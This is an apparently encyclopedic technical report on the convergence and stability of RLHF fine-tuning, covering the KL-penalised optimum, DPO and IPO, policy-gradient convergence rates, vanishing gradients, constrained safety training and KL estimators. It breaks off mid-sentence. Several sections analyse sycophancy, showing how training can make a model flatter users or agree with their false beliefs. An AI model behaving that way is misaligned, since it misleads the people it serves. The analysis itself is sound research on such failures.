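# Convergence and stability of reinforcement learning from human feedback fine-tuning

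## How preference-based fine-tuning works, and what convergence and stability mean

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which people compare answers to the same prompt and developers adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people chose. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Theorists have proved results that partly answer whether this training settles on a stable result, how fast, and what that result is. A separate question is whether the training makes answers more agreeable, longer, more uniform in phrasing or narrower in range.

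Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides training after pretraining into three kinds of optimisation. Instruction tuning teaches the model the format of questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning fits the model to human judgements, which Lambert says largely concern style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning has no such check and uses an estimate of what people like as its training signal, so everything the theorems prove is relative to that estimate.

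### From comparisons to a reward

A pretrained language model has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a policy, and the theory treats the language model as one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good demonstrations of the intended tasks. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. They sample pairs of answers from it, and annotators mark the answer they prefer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning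 then adjusts the policy so that its answers score well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same steps and add that developers repeat them in practice. Many of the theorems on convergence and stability cover only a single pass through these steps.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

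P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent of the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the randomness as coming from the choice of annotator, so 73 per cent means that 73 annotators in a hundred would pick that answer. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one.

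Only differences in reward enter this formula. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore doesn't change any predicted preference, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the final policy either. The unit of reward is fixed, however, because a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Since the model gives each answer a single score, it puts all answers in one order and cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

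### The objective and its unique optimum

Once the reward is in place, the policy training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over answers y of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because text is discrete, developers cannot differentiate this objective through the sampled answer. They commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers, scores each at r − β · log(π/π_ref), and moves probability towards those that score well.

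The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and its inverse η = 1/β is the optimisation pressure, so a smaller β means the policy is optimised more strongly for reward. This report always uses β for the weight and η for the pressure, but notation varies in the literature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the pressure, while Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write η for the weight. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for the weight.

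Besides guarding against errors in the reward, the penalty helps keep the model's answers varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over the answers that tie for first place. This "distribution collapse", as they call it, would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explored every possible answer. They concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

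With the penalty in place, the optimum has an exact formula, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the total is one:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

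Taking logarithms shows that the square bracket equals log(π(y)/π_β(y)) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are identical, so π_β is the only policy that maximises J. The proof requires β > 0 and a finite Z but no other condition on the reward, so it holds whether or not the reward reflects what people want.

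Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the fifth column below.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
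| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The odds between any two answers change by a factor of exp((r − r′)/β), which is very sensitive to β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a preference of 73 per cent, multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and answer C would receive more than 99.99 per cent of the probability. The optimum can therefore distort the preferences it came from, even when the reward is fitted correctly. However, no finite reward gives probability to an answer that the reference policy never produces.

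The formula describes the best of all possible distributions. A neural network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent it, and an algorithm may stop before reaching it. For their main theorems, Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an oracle that returns π_β exactly for any reward. Shapira and colleagues use the formula in their analysis, reasoning that PPO approximates it when run near convergence with an expressive enough network. Determining whether real training comes close to this distribution requires proofs about the algorithms.

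### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence and normalises the result. The formula for π_β has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues treat it as an actual Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the evidence for answer C is 7.39 times as strong as the evidence for A, and halving β would square this ratio. With the original β, the probability of C rises from 0.2 under the reference policy to 0.53 at the optimum.

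On this reading, the training is variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is hard to compute. This follows from the last line of the derivation above, which shows that maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π_β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole sequences of states, extending the equivalence from single answers to agents that act over many steps, and traces it to older work that treats control problems as inference.

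Korbak and colleagues therefore separate modelling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is approximating it. Either can fail without the other. A developer may specify a target that does not capture what people want, or an algorithm may fail to approximate a target that does. Exponentiating the reward is the standard modelling choice, but there are others. A convergence theorem concerns only inference. It bounds how far the trained policy is from π_β but does not show whether π_β was a good target.

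The same paper acknowledges gaps in the Bayesian reading. This reading did not explain why, in other researchers' experiments, the average reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. It also offers little help in choosing β.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

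r(x, y) = β · log(π_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The constant Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(β · log(π_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β · log(π_β(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)))

The worked example confirms this. At β = 0.5, the probability of answer C rises from 0.20 to 0.80, a log ratio of 1.39, and that of answer A falls from 0.50 to 0.04, a log ratio of −2.61 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The difference between the log ratios is 4.00, and multiplying it by β gives 2, the original difference in reward.

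The probability of each human choice now depends only on the policy. DPO replaces π_β with the policy being trained and minimises the average of −log P over the recorded pairs, as when fitting a reward model. It needs no separate reward network and no sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and the step is larger for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward fits the preferences exactly, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

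Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy can fail when preferences are unanimous. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and everyone prefers the first, the Bradley–Terry model can give that preference a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. An infinite difference outweighs any penalty, so the DPO optimum gives the first answer probability 1 whatever the value of β.

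Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning directly, without converting it into a reward:

P(π preferred to μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the policy that supplied the answers for comparison, and the first term is the chance that an annotator prefers an answer from π to one from μ. The optimum has the same form as before, with the reward r(y) replaced by the rate at which y beats a random answer from μ. That rate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty. In the unanimous case, with μ also uniform, the first answer wins three-quarters of the time (it ties with itself and beats the other) and the second wins one-quarter. The optimum then gives the first answer a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, and approaches the reference value of 0.5 as β grows.

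For training on recorded pairs, IPO uses a squared-error loss. It takes the log odds of the winning answer against the losing one under the policy, subtracts the same log odds under the reference policy, and penalizes the squared difference between this gap and 1/(2β). IPO's loss therefore rises once the gap passes 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

### Senses of convergence

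A theorem that training converges can mean several things, and they differ in what they imply about a model's answers.

Gradient methods stop at a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero. This point may be the global optimum, a lesser peak or a saddle. J has a single peak as a function of the answer probabilities, but training adjusts the weights of a network, and as a function of the weights J generally has a more complicated shape. Some papers prove that their setting has no stationary points worse than the global optimum. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features of each answer and that the policy has the exponential form of π_β. They also assume that the training prompts come to cover the range of these features as the number of prompts grows. Under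 these assumptions, every stationary point of the training objective has the same value, so all of them are optimal. Convergence results for networks without such structure usually guarantee only a stationary point.

Convergence in objective value means that J(π) approaches its maximum. Convergence in policy means that the answer probabilities approach those of π_β. With a KL penalty the two are linked by an identity that follows from the derivation above and that Xiong and colleagues prove as a lemma:

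J(π_β) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

In the example at β = 1, the untrained reference policy has a value of 0.70 and the optimum a value of 1.03. The gap of 0.33 is the KL divergence between the two. In general, the gap is β times the divergence, so a policy whose value is within ε of the maximum lies within ε/β of the optimum in KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any trait among its answers then differs from the frequency at the optimum by at most √(ε/(2β)). For ε = 0.01, this allows a difference of 7 percentage points at β = 1 and 22 points at β = 0.1. A near-maximal value therefore constrains the model's behaviour only loosely when the penalty is weak. At β = 0 it may not constrain the behaviour at all, because two answers that tie for the highest reward can split the probability in any proportion.

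Value and policy can also appear to behave differently in experiments. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) plots the course of repeated training in a small neural-network simulation, using a flattened projection. The path appears to oscillate in this projection, although the true utility does not. The projection alone is therefore not enough to judge whether utility has converged. A policy can also keep changing while its utility stays flat.

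Some convergence proofs cover only the average of all the policies produced during training. If the share of answers agreeing with the user alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 at each step, the average policy settles at 0.5, even though no checkpoint agrees at that rate. Developers could deploy the average by picking a random checkpoint for each answer, but they normally release a single model, often the last. The relevant property for such a model is last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the optimum.

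The discussion so far concerns training for more steps on fixed data, which is a different limit from adding more data. Li and colleagues split a trained policy's shortfall into three errors. The optimisation error remains because the algorithm stopped short of a stationary point. The concentration error arises because a finite sample of prompts gives an inaccurate estimate of how good the best policy is. The generalisation error is the gap between the trained policy's performance on the training prompts and on prompts in general. Longer training reduces only the optimisation error. Li and colleagues assume the true reward is known, so none of the three errors includes mistakes in the reward model.

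### Senses of stability

Engineers usually call training stable when it proceeds smoothly, without sudden collapses and without depending much on settings. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and recommend DPO as stable in this sense. Xiong and colleagues list PPO's sensitivity to its settings and to details of the code among the reasons researchers looked for alternatives. A smooth run can still end in a policy that nobody wanted, as happens with DPO when preferences are unanimous.

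In learning theory, an algorithm is uniformly stable to degree ε if replacing any one training example changes the resulting policy's value by at most ε on every prompt. Li and colleagues use this definition, which dates from work by Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002, with prompts as the examples. Stability implies generalisation because, if no single example matters much, the policy cannot have memorised the training set, and its performance there is a fair guide to its performance elsewhere. Stability protects only against accidents of sampling. If most annotators favour flattering answers, replacing one comparison changes almost nothing, and a stable algorithm will reliably learn to flatter.

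A third usage comes from dynamical systems and applies when developers repeat the whole procedure. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models each round as a map from the current policy to the next. The current policy influences both the next reference policy and the answers that people compare, and a separate parameter sets the strength of each influence. At one extreme the reference never changes, and at the other each model stays close to the one before it. A fixed point is a policy that the map leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby policies return to it over later rounds.

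Researchers apply "stability" to different objects within this framework, so readers have to check which one is meant. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), on models that judge their own answers, proves that the policy's condition number stays bounded and converges exponentially fast to a finite value. This result rules out one kind of runaway but doesn't determine which answers the model will give. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) examines how the limit of repeated curation and retraining changes when the reward is perturbed by a bounded amount. It concludes that the limit can withstand errors in the reward only if reference data stays in the training mix.

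### The direction of output bias

Let g(x, y) be a measurable trait of an answer. It might equal 1 when the answer endorses the user's stated belief and 0 when it does not, or it might count words. The direction of output bias is the sign of

E[g under the trained policy] − E[g under the reference policy]

Shapira and colleagues define the shift this way for any trait and apply the definition to sycophancy, which they measure as how often a model agrees with users on prompts that convey a false belief. Bias here is a neutral term that covers a shift towards accuracy as well as one towards flattery.

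If only answer C in the three-answer example agrees with the user, training to the optimum at β = 1 raises the rate of agreement from 0.20 to 0.53. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, so that C earns 0 and A earns 2, training lowers the rate of agreement from 0.20 to 0.04. The optimum is unique in both cases, and the same theorems apply with the same assumptions and convergence rates, because they hold for any reward of the permitted kind. A convergence proof therefore doesn't establish whether training will raise or lower agreement.

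Knowing which answers earn more on average is also not always enough to predict whether fine-tuning makes a trait more common. The reward tilt of a trait is the average learned reward of answers that have it minus the average for those that lack it. Suppose only answer B has the trait. B has a reward of 1, and the other two answers average 0.57 under the reference policy, so the tilt is positive. B's share rises from 0.30 to 0.32 at β = 2, but it is only 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.5, because probability shifts from the other two answers to C. The sign of the shift at a given β depends on the covariance between the trait and the exponentiated reward across the reference policy's answers, which Shapira and colleagues state as a theorem.

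A proof of last-iterate convergence in policy would let researchers replace the trained model with the optimum π_β and use the formula to calculate how answers shift, provided they know the reference policy, β and the learned reward. The developer chooses the reference policy and β. How the learned reward varies with agreement, length or phrasing depends on the annotators and on how the reward model is fitted, so researchers have to derive it from assumptions about these or measure it.

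## Proofs that policy-gradient training reaches the optimum of a fixed reward

With a fixed reward model, training adjusts a network's weights in small gradient-ascent steps instead of computing the optimum π_β from its formula. Theorists have proved that these steps reach the optimum in simplified versions of the problem. The convergence rates they prove depend heavily on how often the starting model already gives the better answers.

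### The policy gradient

The average reward changes with the weights θ only through the answer probabilities. Differentiating it gives the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[(r(y) − r̄) · ∇ log π_θ(y)]

The expectation is over answers from the current policy, and r̄ is their average reward. Subtracting r̄ leaves the expectation unchanged but makes estimates less noisy. An algorithm can estimate the gradient from sampled answers. If there is a KL penalty, PPO's penalised score replaces r(y).

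A language model converts raw scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. Most of the proofs simplify the model to a table with a separate adjustable logit θ_y for every possible answer to a prompt. For such a tabular policy the gradient is

∂J/∂θ_y = π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

Because of the factor π(y), a rare answer gets only a small push, however good it is.

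Take a prompt with two answers, where the better one has probability p and a reward higher by Δ. Its logit rises at the rate p(1−p)Δ and the other logit falls at the same rate. The chain rule then gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)²Δ

For small steps, time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At p = 0.5 the probability grows at 0.125Δ. At p = 0.01 it grows at about 0.0002Δ, which is about 640 times slower. Solving the equation gives a time of about 54/Δ for p to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and less than 7/Δ for it to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Progress slows again as p approaches 1 and the worse answer becomes rare. The remaining shortfall in reward then shrinks like 1/(2t).

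### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

If J were a concave function of the logits, any uphill path would lead to its maximum. It isn't, even for a single prompt, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show by example. Proofs of global convergence therefore rely on a weaker property, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for all θ,

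‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ μ · (J* − J(θ))

where J* is the maximum. The gradient can then be small only when J is close to its maximum. This rules out lesser peaks and saddles. It also gives a rate. Gradient ascent in very small steps raises J at the rate ‖∇J‖², so the gap shrinks at a rate of at least μ times its own size, and after time t it is at most e^(−μt) times what it was. Steps of ordinary size need one more property, smoothness, which limits how fast the gradient can change and so prevents overshooting. The guarantee for SAIL, a method that trains on freshly generated comparisons, uses the same condition.

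The average reward of a softmax policy does not satisfy the condition with any single constant. Mei and colleagues prove a weaker inequality, in which y* is the best answer:

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≥ π(y*) · (J* − J(θ))

It falls short because squaring both sides also squares the gap. The gradient therefore fades faster as the policy approaches the maximum, and convergence slows from exponential to a rate of 1/t. The objective can also be almost flat wherever the policy rarely gives the best answer, because of the factor π(y*).

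### Rates with and without a penalty

Mei and colleagues turn this inequality into a convergence theorem by showing that π(y*) never falls below some positive number c during training. The gap after t steps is then at most a constant multiple of 1/(c²t). If the policy starts uniform over K answers, the bound is 5K²/t. They also prove that the gap is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best answers, so no sharper analysis could improve on the 1/t rate.

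For language models, the constant in the convergence bound is very large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, and the bound contains the square of that number. The bound guarantees eventual convergence but gives developers no useful estimate of training time.

Even with only three answers, the starting policy can greatly affect how long training takes to reach the optimum. Mei and colleagues set the rewards to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and ran the exact gradient from two policies that both gave the worst answer 94 per cent of the time. When the best answer started at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped those two shares, the policy moved towards the second-best answer and took more than 7,000 steps to escape it. The best answer lost probability for part of that run. If developers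 stop training early, the model can therefore have moved away from the behaviour that longer training would produce.

Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across answers, speeds up convergence. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap to the optimum of the reward plus the bonus shrinks exponentially. The bonus keeps every answer's probability above a positive floor, so the gradient doesn't vanish before the policy reaches that optimum. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. A KL penalty with any other reference is equivalent to an entropy bonus with the reward changed to r(y) + β · log π_ref(y). The exponential rate therefore extends to tabular RLHF with a fixed reward, with different constants, as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability.

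*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that the penalty can keep the policy from the optimum and disrupts the convergence guarantee of standard PPO. This objection is fair if the target is the policy with the highest raw reward, but if the target is π_β, the penalty is part of the objective and explains the faster rate.

### How small the constants can be

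An exponential rate e^(−μt) is useful only if μ is not tiny. In the two-answer case, the rate near the optimum is μ = 2βp*(1−p*), where p* is the better answer's probability under π_β. Suppose Δ = 1 and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. At β = 1, the remaining error in the log odds falls by a factor of e about every 2.5 units of time. At β = 0.1, DPO's default, the same reduction takes about 110,000 units. The slow phase does little harm here because it affects only the last fraction of a percentage point of the better answer's probability, but it is harmful when the model still rarely gives the answer it ought to learn.

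Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, work out the constant for general tabular problems. They first show that policies with probabilities very close to zero are always worse under the penalised objective than slightly more spread-out ones, so training can raise any such probability to a fixed floor without loss. Above that floor the inequality holds with one constant, which gives a true Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They use this condition to prove that the final policy converges when the algorithm estimates gradients from samples. For softmax with a KL or entropy penalty, however, the constant is exponentially small in the parameters of the problem, and the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best unpenalised reward grows exponentially in 1/ε.

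They propose replacing the softmax with an "f-softargmax", which converts logits to probabilities using another divergence, and using the same divergence as the penalty. With the Tsallis family of divergences, the required number of samples becomes polynomial, at best proportional to 1/ε¹² multiplied by powers of other parameters. This is an exponential improvement, but the 1/ε¹² factor is still 10¹² at ε = 0.1. The other parameters include the inverse of the smallest reference probability, and this inverse is extremely large for whole text answers. They tested the new parameterisation in PPO on two small control tasks and found gains, but they did not train language models.

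A chain of decisions can also slow convergence. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) build a problem with at most three actions per state, a uniform starting policy and exact gradients. The policy at each key state in the chain can be learned only after the policies at later states have settled, and learning it takes roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places earlier in the learning order. If the first state took 1,000 steps, five such increases would bring the total to about 10^23 steps. The example shows that exact gradients and a uniform starting policy are not enough to ensure a good convergence rate. It doesn't show that RLHF, which scores one finished answer, behaves this way, because the example uses discounted rewards over a long horizon and a specially built environment.

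The same paper contrasts this with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the probabilities. Its known convergence bound does not grow with the number of states. In the two-answer case, the natural gradient removes one factor of p(1−p) and gives dp/dt = p(1−p)Δ, so learning at p = 0.01 is only about 25 times slower than at p = 0.5. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO, which developed from natural-gradient methods, works well in practice. Results on language models give reason to doubt that PPO keeps this advantage.

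### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound that holds for any network with a softmax output. For a prompt x and answers of length L,

‖∇J(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · G · STD(r)^(2/3)

STD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers to x, and G measures how strongly the logits depend on the weights. If nearly all of the model's likely answers get about the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if the average reward is far below the maximum. The bound for PPO's gradient has an extra term for how far the policy has moved since the last batch. That term is zero at the start of each iteration, so PPO has the same flat regions as the plain policy gradient. Optimisers such as Adam do not solve this problem, because they rescale the gradient of the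 whole batch, and such a prompt still contributes little to it compared with the others.

The effect appears in experiments on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of them contained many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a text, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB, where most low-variation prompts already scored well, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Failure to sample good answers could have produced the same pattern, so Razin, Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers for which they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the low-variation inputs, while supervised training solved them quickly.

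For a linear model, reinforcement learning provably needs time of order 1/STD² to make the correct answer the most likely one, while supervised training needs time of order log(1/STD). The two-answer equations show a similar contrast. Supervised training on the better answer raises p at the rate 2p(1−p)², which for rare answers is proportional to p, rather than to p² as in reinforcement learning. This helps explain why developers start with supervised fine-tuning. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after a supervised phase. Supervised training on 1 per cent of the inputs, for 40 per cent of the usual steps, recovered 96 per cent of the full benefit. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not raise the training reward.

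### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Researchers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but the policy gradient depends on those gaps. The central theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient ascent needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, where V is the variance of the learned reward across the starting policy's answers, averaged over prompts. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. For tabular policies, the paper proves that training with such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good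 answer far above the rest.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues compressed the differences in that reward without changing its ranking, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training with this model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with learned reward models that had higher variance but accuracies of only around 60 to 75 per cent, although all of them had the same overall scale. Variance correlated at 0.98 with the first-epoch gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one constructed to demonstrate the effect.

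The advantage of the less accurate reward models faded with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could decline. Policies trained with more accurate models also reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. Variance determines how quickly a policy moves, and accuracy affects whether it improves as it moves.

### Which behaviours change first

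Training first changes behaviours that already vary among the model's own answers and that the reward model scores differently. Early in training, a large reward for something the model almost never does can have less effect than a small reward for something it does half the time.

Consider two prompts, each with its own tabular policy. On one, half the answers open with praise for the user, and praise earns 0.1 more. On the other, 1 per cent of answers correct a false premise, and a correction earns 1.0 more. With β = 0.1 and the starting policy as the reference, the equations give:

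| Behaviour | Reward lead | At the start | After 10 units of time | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with praise | 0.1 | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| Correcting the premise | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 99.6% |

At the start, praise grows about 64 times as fast as correction. Stopping training at that point would produce a model that flatters more and hardly ever corrects the user, even though the reward favours correction ten times as strongly as praise and the optimum consists almost entirely of corrections. The KL penalty doesn't cause the delay, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

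Razin, Zhou and colleagues point out that trying to reverse a model's existing behaviour is a typical cause of low reward variation. If a model agrees with the user in nearly every sample, training has few disagreeing answers to reinforce, and agreement can persist even under a reward that penalises it. The final optimum and the early direction of change therefore need separate analysis. Razin, Wang and colleagues note that developers commonly run only a few epochs, so the early direction may matter more than the optimum for released models.

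### Training under a safety constraint

Some developers maximise a helpfulness reward subject to a minimum average score from a separate safety model. The usual method gives the constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0. The policy is trained to maximise helpfulness plus λ times the safety score, minus the KL penalty, while λ rises when the average safety score is below the minimum and falls when it is above. The solution is a saddle point, a maximum over policies and a minimum over multipliers.

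Updating the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety constraint, at the same time can make them cycle. A high multiplier makes the policy cautious, the multiplier then falls, the policy becomes less safe, and the multiplier rises again. In the simplest saddle-point problems, each step moves them slightly further from the solution, and only the average over all steps converges. The final model may then violate the constraint even if the average satisfies it.

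Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, stop the circling with a prediction step. The algorithm first predicts the next policy and price, then updates each using the prediction for the other. They prove that the distance from the current policy and price to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy satisfies the constraints by a margin, and that the reference policy gives every answer at least a fixed positive probability. It also assumes exact optimisation over all distributions. For policies with trainable parameters, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the error in each update.

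Their illustration has two answers. One scores 1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for safety, and the other scores 0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so the constraint allows the helpful answer at most 30 per cent of the time. With a step size of 0.6, the standard method oscillates and the optimistic one converges. Linearising the standard updates around the solution, with the policy and Lagrange multiplier updated simultaneously, shows that errors grow at a step size of 0.6 but shrink at any step size below about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps the oscillation. The experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model also used deliberately large step sizes. The optimistic method gave better reward and safety scores in those experiments, but the implementation used PPO-style updates for the policy and applied the prediction only to the multiplier, so it was not the algorithm in the theorem.

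### Instability from the penalty itself

The theorems treat the KL penalty as exact, but it is a sum over all possible answers, so in practice programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimators that use the ratio ρ = π_ref/π for each sampled token. K1 is −log ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which usually varies less. Both are correct on average when the samples come from the current policy. But training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimate that is correct on average can have the wrong gradient, because changing the weights also changes which answers the policy samples.

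The result depends on where the program puts the estimate. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with checkable answers and compared the four combinations:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
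| K1 in the loss | Zero, so no penalty, only noise | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a different divergence | Stable |

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, usually puts K3 in the loss. For each token, this gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged, so stable training approaches a different optimum. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, treating each answer as one token, C's share at β = 0.1 would be about 95 per cent instead of more than 99.99 per cent. Calculating output bias from π_β would therefore give the wrong result for a model trained this way, even if training had fully converged. Shah and colleagues found that the correct version, K1 in the reward, also gave better test results. When the samples came from an older copy of the policy, as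 in much large-scale training, none of the four versions gave an unbiased gradient.

PPO also limits change relative to the current policy by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that this limit increasingly conflicts with the one that keeps the model close to the starting policy. As the current policy π_t moves away from the starting policy π_0, they say, the set of policies close to both shrinks, and good policies outside it become unreachable. They instead use two explicit KL penalties, giving a share α of the total weight β to the penalty for moving away from π_0 and the rest to the penalty for moving away from π_t. In their test on helpfulness prompts, judged by another language model, standard PPO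 beat the starting model 81 per cent of the time, and the two versions with both penalties beat it 88 and 90 per cent of the time.

The mathematics suggests a more limited conflict. The clipping region moves along with the policy, so with exact updates it would slow training without moving the optimum. The new method does move it. Its exact update is

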